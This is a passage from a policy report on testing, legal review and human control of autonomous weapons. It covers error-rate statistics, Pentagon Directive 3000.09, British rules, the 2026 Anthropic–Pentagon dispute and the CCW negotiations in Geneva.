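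Adding a second classifier does not reliably reduce the testing needed, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, even separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose a weapon attacks only when two classifiers agree, and each has a false alarm rate of 2%. If their errors were unrelated, the pair's rate would be 0.04%, and testers would need only about 150 error-free encounters for each classifier instead of 6,000 for the pair. But if 4% of civilian vehicles are hard to recognise, and each classifier wrongly flags half of those and no others, each still has a rate of 2%, while together they wrongly flag 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1% of civilian vehicles, or 25 times as many.

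Littlewood and Strigini still accept that testing can support accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Testing seems able to demonstrate a false alarm rate of 0.05% if the army can gather enough varied traffic. A device that must almost never release a weapon without authorisation probably needs a failure rate too low for tests alone to demonstrate. Its designers can keep it simple and prove mathematically that the design has certain properties, but the proof applies to a description of the device, which may leave out something in the real world.

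### Choosing the pass mark

Human performance is an obvious pass mark, because a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces should spare civilians. The guidebook recommends human standards as a baseline for autonomous systems, but cautions that suitable standards may not exist and that some depend on experts' subjective judgement.

Testers could measure human performance by showing trained crews recordings whose contents are known. The crews would need the same sensor data and time limit as the weapon. The recordings would need to include a realistic share of military vehicles, because people who see a rocket launcher in every second clip will start to expect one. Sixty crews watching 100 clips each would provide 6,000 judgements, though those made by the same crew are not fully independent.

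Recordings leave out much of a crew's job in combat, where it might radio a nearby patrol or wait for a better view, and might also be exhausted or afraid. Records of past strikes include these conditions, but armies do not investigate every strike, and unreported mistakes make people look more accurate than they are. The result can also depend on which people the weapon is compared with. A weapon may do better than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint but worse than a rested operator who uses the same software for advice, which is the comparison Asaro prefers.

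Even a fair comparison with people may set too low a standard. If a crew detected 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of civilian ones, only about a third of the vehicles it flagged in the original traffic would be military. A weapon with the same detection rate that wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles would make half as many of these errors, but slightly more than half of the vehicles it attacked would still be civilian.

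An absolute rate avoids that result, but no single rate suits every place. With only 10 civilian vehicles instead of 990, the weapon's false alarm rate could be 5%, a hundred times higher, and 95% of its flags would still be right. An absolute rate alone could also let an army replace crews with a weapon that raises more false alarms than they do. If crews wrongly flagged only 0.02% of civilian vehicles, a weapon that just met the 0.05% standard would raise two and a half times as many false alarms.

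Requiring a weapon to meet both marks, the absolute one and the one set by human crews, protects civilians better than requiring either alone. The main objection is that an army might have to keep using error-prone crews because a better machine had missed the absolute mark. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons often fail. This objection is a good reason to relax the absolute mark when somebody has to act anyway, for instance to stop a missile aimed at a city, but a poor one when the army could wait or call off the attack.

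Testers should also look at which types of vehicle a weapon misjudges, because every copy of the weapon can share the same fault, whereas a crew that misjudges one type of lorry may be the only crew to do so.

### Can operators predict what the weapon will do?

A weapon's predictability needs to be tested separately from its error rate. A weapon that always mistakes one model of flatbed lorry for a rocket launcher has a serious fault, but an officer who knows about it can keep the weapon away from towns where people drive that model. A weapon that makes fewer errors, but in no visible pattern, gives the officer much less to plan with. The Department of Defense manual covers how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to react.

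Testers could show operators a scene and the weapon's settings, ask what it will attack, and then run the weapon. The useful measures are the share of the weapon's attacks that operators predicted and the share of predicted attacks that happened. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because, if the weapon attacks in only 2% of scenes, an operator who always predicts "no attack" will be right 98% of the time without understanding anything about the weapon.

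The software's explanations of its decisions also need testing, because a display may give a plausible reason that had no influence on the decision. Testers could train a copy of the classifier with a known fault, such as reacting to a painted stripe, and see whether its explanations help people identify the stripe as the cause.

Diplomats have disagreed about whether to say that states should ensure a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. An earlier draft in Geneva included this wording, but the December 2025 draft left it out. Human Rights Watch asked for its return, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without it. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft again contained similar requirements. An officer could reasonably object to requiring explainability, since soldiers have long used missiles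 whose workings they could not explain. Before an attack, predicting what the weapon will hit probably matters more than explaining how it selects targets, but investigators need that explanation afterwards to find the fault and decide who should have noticed it.

### What the Pentagon tests and what it publishes

American guidance has become much more detailed since late 2024. A testing manual took effect that December, and two guidebooks for earlier stages of testing followed in 2025, the first being the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) considers rigorous test methods for military AI more critical than ever. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools as "still emerging".

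While it was adding guidance, the Pentagon cut the office that checks operational tests. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over inadequately tested weapons such as the M16 rifle. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E oversees them and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites a review that found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid deployment of the best weapons.

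According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), Hegseth's plan cut the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. In a critical letter to Hegseth, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) and House instead counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The office's oversight list fell from 265 weapon programmes to 173. On these figures, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six.

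Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. This is possible because the services still have their own testers. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. It reported that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know well. Staff said this increased the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list, according to the letter.

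Outsiders also have less information now. DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March 2026, but by the end of July the Pentagon had removed the annual reports from the office's website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the end of public reporting. The watchdog group POGO quotes the Pentagon's explanation that the removal was "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The group found that the files were still reachable on 17 August and posted links to them. The law already addresses the risk that a detailed list of weaknesses could help an enemy, by letting the office classify sensitive findings and requiring a separate public version.

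The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its 10 authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers another GAO review, of projects that included weapons for target recognition and for countering camouflage. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. These findings make it harder to rely on the written guidance alone, though they do not establish that any particular autonomous weapon was inadequately tested.

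Few published results from 2025 and 2026 help to show how reliable autonomous weapons are. Ukraine's September 2026 drone trials did not measure how often the software mistakes civilians for targets. Small trials would also provide little evidence of reliability. Ten successful flights out of ten would show with 95% confidence only that a drone fails less than about 26% of the time.

### An open battlefield or a narrow task

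Critics of autonomous weapons argue that no test can cover every condition on an open battlefield. The Department of Defense guidebook supports this argument, estimating that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other conditions could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Just ten conditions with eight possible values each produce 8^10, or about 1.1 billion, combinations.

The number of combinations is less of an obstacle than it looks. The rule of 3/n holds whether there are a thousand possible scenes or a trillion, as long as the test scenes are a random sample of those the weapon will meet, just as a poll of 1,000 people chosen at random can reveal a good deal about a country of 300 million. The critics have a much stronger argument about the sample, because testers cannot draw one at random from a war that has not happened, and the enemy will try to make that war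 unlike the test.

Defenders reply that a weapon does not need approval for every battlefield. The guidebook recommends "task-based certification", in which testers clear a system only for particular tasks where the evidence is strong enough, much as a trainee pilot earns permission for one kind of flying at a time. A weapon might be cleared only to attack certain classes of warship in open sea by day. If this restriction fixes six of the ten conditions, the other four still allow 8^4 = 4,096 combinations. More usefully, the army can record the shipping in that area for a month and test the weapon on the ships actually found there.

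This is a good answer as long as the weapon stays within the task it was tested for. But soldiers often find new uses for their equipment. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could see whether the new method worked. If a commander sends an autonomous weapon on a task outside its tests, nobody may be in a position to notice that it is choosing badly.

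A test result may also depend on a condition that the weapon cannot check, such as having only ten civilian vehicles in the area. Someone then has to count the vehicles shortly before launch and keep watching the traffic.

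## Legal review and approval for greater autonomy

If a weapon is reliable enough only where civilian traffic is light, that limit must become a condition that commanders have to obey. For parties to Additional Protocol I, setting such conditions is largely a task for the legal review under Article 36, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

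Each state carries out its own reviews, and no international body checks the results. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before states concluded the treaty. The 2026 elements also contain a clause on legal reviews.

### How an Article 36 review works

The reviewers first establish what the weapon is and how the armed forces intend to use it. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider the weapon's normal, expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. For an autonomous weapon, this use includes the target profile, the area and duration of the search, and how people will supervise the weapon. "Attacking enemy radars" is too vague to review, but "attacking one type of air-defence radar for up to six hours over uninhabited desert" is specific enough.

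Next, the reviewers check whether any treaty their state has joined bans or restricts this kind of weapon. Allies can reach different answers. Norway could not accept a shell full of ordinary bomblets because it has joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States could because it has not joined.

The reviewers then apply the general prohibitions. The law bans weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The Protocol also bans weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Autonomy has little effect on suffering, which depends on the warhead, but it greatly affects whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military objective.

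With a rifle, the review can largely stop there, because the soldier who fires it will apply the rules on distinction and proportionality. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that soldier's work, so reviewers must also ask whether a commander who uses the weapon as planned could still verify targets, weigh civilian harm and cancel an attack. Article 36 favours this broader review because it refers to the whole Protocol and to "any other rule of international law" that binds the state. The broader review is also useful in practice, because the commander may have no later chance to correct a wrong target profile. Some lawyers would still apply the rules on distinction and proportionality only to each attack, and not in the review.

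The evidence should include test reports, error rates for different kinds of object and traffic, the weapon's behaviour when it loses contact, and trials with ordinary operators. Lawyers need engineers to help them interpret this material, and data that does not come only from the manufacturer. Reviewers who trusted the makers of the M85 bomblet would have based their approval on a failure rate about a tenth of the one later measured in Lebanon.

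The reviewers can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for changes or more tests, or reject it. For the radar-seeking aircraft, they might allow six-hour patrols over desert and forbid any patrol within 20 kilometres of a town. To protect anyone, such a condition has to appear in the operator's manual and the rules of engagement, and preferably in the software that accepts the search area.

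Fewer than 20 states are known to conduct regular reviews, according to most published estimates, a small minority of the Protocol's parties. Others may conduct them without announcing it. A small army that imports its weapons may rely on the seller's review, even though the seller may have joined different treaties and tested the weapon in different terrain.

Governments rarely publish the results of their weapons reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. A frank review of an autonomous weapon would describe the conditions in which it fails, which an enemy could exploit. It might also contain the manufacturer's secrets or legal advice that the government would not want quoted in court. US Army lawyers did publish their review of a combat shotgun in 1997, but a shotgun involves little sensitive information. Because so few reviews are public, outsiders cannot tell whether one has ever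 stopped an autonomous weapon.

### When the weapon changes after approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, covers software updates. It requires new senior approval for a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved.

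Small changes can add up to a substantial one. Suppose engineers update a weapon every two weeks, and each update raises its false alarm rate by a tenth. No single increase looks large, but after 26 updates the rate has gone from 0.05% to about 0.6%. In the earlier traffic of 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 95% to 62%. The directive rightly compares a new version with the one that officials approved, but this works only if somebody keeps the approved version and tests each update against it rather than the previous update.

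The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software on new data. Engineers can then correct a dangerous fault in days, but they also produce new versions faster than a committee can review them. Reviewers could decide in advance which changes need only routine tests, such as a fix to fuel management, and which cancel the approval, such as a retrained classifier. Sorting changes in advance doesn't help with a weapon that keeps learning during missions, since the version that attacks may not have existed when the reviewers met. Reviewers could approve such a weapon only if its learning stays within limits that it cannot change.

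Networks create a similar problem without any new software. With 20 sensors, 5 recognition programs and 10 launchers, an army can form 1,000 different chains from sensor to weapon. A launcher that passed its review using live drone images might later receive coordinates from a two-hour-old satellite image, after the lorry in the image has left. The launcher and the satellite could both be working properly, but nobody would have reviewed them together.

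CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software chain as a weapon system. At least one group would then be accountable for how the parts work together, but it would still need to know where the chain ends, which is the difficulty Sari found in the 2026 definition. A more modest option is to review each component and set conditions for every chain that includes it, such as a maximum age for target data. Under such a limit, the launcher would reject the two-hour-old coordinates whatever their source.

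### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has not changed since. The weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see the weapon's status.

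The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than reducing risk as far as possible. This definition is sensible, since the lowest possible risk would require never firing the weapon, but the directive gives no number for "acceptable", so the officials who approve each weapon have to choose one.

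Most autonomous weapons outside a few defensive uses need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and doctrine make it possible |
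| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The first review lets officials reject a bad idea before the department has spent heavily on it. The second relies on evidence from testing, so poor testing would weaken it.

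Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by striking materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by striking materiel
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jamming.

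Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. A ship's Phalanx gun fits the second exemption, which is well justified because the crew may die while waiting for permission to fire. The third exemption is harder to justify. It doesn't mention sudden or massed attacks, and a manned boat is arguably materiel. A gun on an empty drone boat might therefore fire on approaching sailors to protect the boat, even though none of the senior officials had reviewed the weapon.

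The first exemption raises the question of what counts as an operator-selected target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may find some from another unit. The operator selected a specific group, but the drones must now determine which tanks belonged to it. The article calls for the Pentagon to settle such cases.

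In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define "urgent" or set an expiry date for the waiver. But the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, because the waiver covers only the rules on senior review and those duties appear elsewhere in the directive.

War on the Rocks stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force before launch. Both points are consistent with the directive's text. The directive is a procedure for approving these weapons, and its value depends on how strictly officials apply it. The Pentagon has said little about that, and in 2023 it did not disclose which systems had gone through senior review (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use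 of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in drone strikes.

### Orders to rewrite the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report that relays the Washington Post. In early December, the 2023 text still seemed to be the latest public version, though an unpublished revision may exist.

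In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement of appropriate human judgement. That probably overstates the memo's effect, since the president was still ordering an update of the directive in June. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described the requirement as already established.

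Under the president's memorandum, AI must be reliable and controllable, but agencies should also remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how rewriting its autonomous weapons policy in 90 days would protect American troops from their own weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. This military argument for careful review may persuade officials who are not persuaded by humanitarian arguments.

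A Senate committee took a different approach in June with a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include some means of stopping them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. Read literally, the supervision requirement would exclude a munition that nobody can contact after launch. A related bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) raises the same difficulty because it would have personnel "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. These were still proposals when the Arms Control Association reported on them.

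### Britain's risk-based rules

Britain is a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews at several points while the Ministry of Defence develops or buys a weapon. The centre described its method publicly in 2016 but does not publish individual reviews.

The British Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, date from November 2024 and set a standard of "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. Wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", combining phrases that diplomats in Geneva treat as competing.

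JSP 936 covers all of the ministry's AI, including software unconnected to weapons. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. A British programme like Maven would fall under these rules, whereas the American senior reviews apply only to weapons. The strike on the school in Minab is a good argument for the broader scope, because software recommended the target from an outdated record. The American directive is stricter in naming the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. Under a risk-based system like the British one, a team that underrates its own project's risk may escape close scrutiny.

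Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This promise is narrower than it seems, because British doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent. No weapon of the time could do that, and under that definition Phalanx was merely automated.

### Widening autonomy in stages

The American directive does not require a weapon to prove itself in one category (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous) before it moves to the next. Arkin wanted a gradual introduction, and the Pentagon's testing guidebook recommends clearing systems task by task. The table combines these ideas into a possible scheme. The four ways of operating and many of the tests already exist, but the rule that a system must qualify for each step and the grounds for returning it to an earlier one are proposals.

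| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Grounds for sending the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Good results on unseen data from the intended region | Outdated records, or errors concentrated on one kind of object |
| Approval of each attack | The software matches or beats people who judged the same targets without seeing its advice | Operators approve false targets that testers have planted |
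| Veto | Supervisors catch planted errors at a realistic workload | Supervisors miss errors, or stop commands arrive too late |
| Alone within limits | The weapon makes few errors that a veto would have had to prevent, and its fail-safe mechanisms work under jamming | An unexplained attack on a protected person or object, a retrained classifier, or traffic outside the assumed range |

The last step is the easiest to misjudge, because a supervised weapon's record reflects its supervisors' interventions as well as its own target selection. Suppose a weapon selects 2,000 targets and its supervisors can veto each attack. They stop 20 attacks, and investigators later find that 16 of these would have hit civilian targets and that the supervisors missed 4 other civilian targets. The weapon has therefore attacked 4 civilian targets in 1,980 strikes, or 0.2%. Without the veto, it would have attacked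 20 in 2,000, or 1%, which is about five times the rate.

If all 20 civilian targets were in towns, reviewers might let the weapon operate alone in open country, provided it had encountered enough civilian vehicles there for the absence of errors to be evidence of reliability. They should also ask where the link was working, because supervised attacks depend on it and an army wants solo operation mainly for when the link is down. Jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt the weapon's navigation, a problem that would not appear in the record of supervised attacks.

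If supervisors have never vetoed a strike, either the weapon made no mistakes or they stopped checking. Investigators can tell which only by examining a sample of strikes afterwards. This becomes difficult once the weapon operates alone, because a munition that explodes destroys its own recordings. To preserve some recordings, the army could send some munitions on the same patrols with a recorder in place of the warhead.

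Moving between stages may take only a change of settings. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone was therefore operating one stage of autonomy below the one advertised. Directive 3000.09 forbids commanders to move a weapon from an exempt use to one that requires senior review without senior approval, but there may be no physical barrier to doing so.

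War creates pressure for more autonomy. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025 that reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator. A Ukrainian commander who loses most of his drones to jamming has good reason to want the same capability, and little reason to report errors that would get it withdrawn. The power to return a system to a lower level of autonomy should therefore belong to someone outside both the unit that uses it and the programme that built it. Some weapons should start above the lowest level. If an operator had to approve each shot from a ship's gun that has four seconds to stop a missile, the gun would fire too late to protect the ship.

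### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon decide alone when a system was ready for greater autonomy. It had supplied its model Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two exclusions. On 27 February, Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI.

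In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

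The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could decide whether current AI was ready than about whether it was. The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on readiness. The Pentagon's testing manual does not yet cover generative AI, which includes Claude. Models have improved a great deal since February, but nobody has published false alarm rates for a model that selects targets in realistic traffic. The reliability of autonomous weapons that do not need a language model, such as munitions that home on radar signals, is a separate question.

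The Pentagon has a strong case that the government, rather than a company, should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and officers answer for the attacks they order. A model that its supplier could switch off during a battle would also endanger the troops who depend on it. The president's June memorandum addresses this risk by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they rely on for their missions. It also orders them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz describe this rule as largely a response to the fight with Anthropic.

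Refusing to sell a product for a certain use is different from disabling it after delivery. An engine maker can decline to certify its engine for helicopters without claiming authority over military operations. It may also know about faults that the buyer has not found. A supplier's warning should count as evidence in the Pentagon's two senior reviews, and officials who overrule it should have to record why.

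On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither court decided whether Claude could safely select targets.

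A contract that allows "any lawful use" also provides less protection than it may appear to. The law of war applies to every use, but Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive without Congress's approval. OpenAI said that its agreement barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a change in the policy would change the protection. The Senate committee's draft would close this gap by making appropriate human judgement a legal requirement. A contract for any lawful use would then include that requirement, whichever company supplied the model.

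## Negotiating international rules, 2014 to 2026

A Pentagon directive or an act of Congress binds only American forces. Rules that also bind an opponent require an agreement between states, and most of the work on such an agreement has taken place in Geneva under the CCW.

The 1980 convention contains general provisions and leaves the rules on particular weapons to five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye.

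The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a proposal by formally objecting. A single state can also delay the meeting itself, because the parties confirm their agenda and rules of procedure by consensus too. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, Russia's delegate accepted the rules for the expert group's final session on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against states, and said the decision would be void if they did.

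The major military powers take part in the CCW because other states cannot outvote them, and a rule they have accepted is more likely to change what their forces do. However, negotiations can move only as fast as the least willing state allows. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated separate treaties outside the CCW, concluded in 1997 and 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

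### From informal talks to a working draft

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place the next year. In 2016 they set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts. It produced 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Among other things, the principles affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

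Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) reports that the group went further, concluding that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the task.

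Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for the 30 days of formal meetings that followed. In 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further draft in December 2025, a revision in June 2026, a draft final report in July, and a new version of that report on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end.

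### The December 2025 draft and the adopted elements

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the 2026 elements (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), as the chair, delegations and Human Rights Watch described them after the adoption.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | A ban on using them, and a duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them | Restrictions on such weapons, but no clause on making or transferring them |
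| Weapons with unforeseeable effects | A ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | No such ban |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five groups of measures | "Control and human judgment", with fewer measures |
| Changes that the weapon makes to its mission | Human intervention needed for significant changes | No such clause |
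| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism | Probably some version of the clause, since no delegation listed it among the cuts |
| Testing | Tests and realistic simulations, so that users understand the weapon's limits | A requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, with the technical features of tests left for later |
| Legal review | New weapons and significant modifications | New weapons |
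| Bias | Measures against biased data and automation bias | Measures against bias, less firm than Mexico wanted |
| Accountability | Responsibility stays with people, and states investigate incidents | Responsibility stays with people, with practical implementation left for later |

Brazil's delegate criticised the loss of the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, saying that existing law already contains it. If so, the ban still applies, but the draft would have explicitly applied it to autonomous weapons. A lawyer could have cited that text against a commander who released a munition without being able to foresee what it might hit.

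The chair removed the clause on making and transferring weapons because he could not find an acceptable verb for it. On 3 September, he told the group that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He left the subject to any future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this, according to the United Nations transcript. Armenia's delegate also wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that exported weapons end up with somebody other than the buyer. Without the clause, the elements deal mainly with use and do not discourage states from building and selling a weapon that nobody can use lawfully.

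The section on human control changed in scope as well as wording. The December draft linked control to compliance with international law as a whole. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text covers only IHL. The chair described its scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many states understand to include human rights law. The group also deleted references to ethical considerations, design and development. The last two deletions matter in practice because engineers decide much of what a commander can control, such as whether the weapon can receive a stop command.

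The adopted text omits the June 2026 draft's references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which were an important safeguard on testing. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil's delegate made a common complaint, saying that all previous versions of the rolling text had included these references. However, the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS had left them out, and they returned only in 2026.

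Dropping reviews of modified weapons is a clear step back from the December draft, which would have had states review any change with a significant effect on targeting, such as a retrained classifier. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to settle when and how to review modifications. France's delegate also listed the subject among those still to be resolved.

The chair also shortened the provisions on accountability, but kept more of them. He explained on 3 September that one paragraph now kept only its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The December draft would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. Mexico's delegate wanted stronger provisions on accountability and traceability.

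### The last day and a half

Several delegations had hoped the draft of 3 September would be the final compromise. Switzerland's delegate called it a minimum basis and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. Brazil's delegate said further dilution would be "untenable". South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood.

More cuts followed. That draft still included safeguards on reliability, which Armenia's delegate welcomed, and a clause on weapons changing their own mission parameters. The clause was apparently still there on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye's delegate stated for the record how Türkiye understood it. The chair then suspended the meeting and asked delegations to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a session run past its deadline. Delegations adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th. The following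 week, Norway and France listed limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing elements.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria's delegate said "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Outsiders usually cannot tell which state demanded which cut, because the group discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal session on the evening of 3 September.

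The states that had warned against dilution still accepted the result because they needed a report as the basis for a treaty. A state that sees no need for new rules loses little if talks fail, so it has more bargaining power under consensus, especially on the last night of negotiations.

### "Monumental" or "watered down"

In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result" when he presented it to the preparatory meeting. The group had agreed for the first time on a description of the weapons, the need for human judgement, and measures to reduce risk, at a time when disarmament talks in Geneva rarely produce much of substance. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Consensus means that no party objected, so the 128 states, which are the convention's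 full membership, did not necessarily endorse every paragraph.

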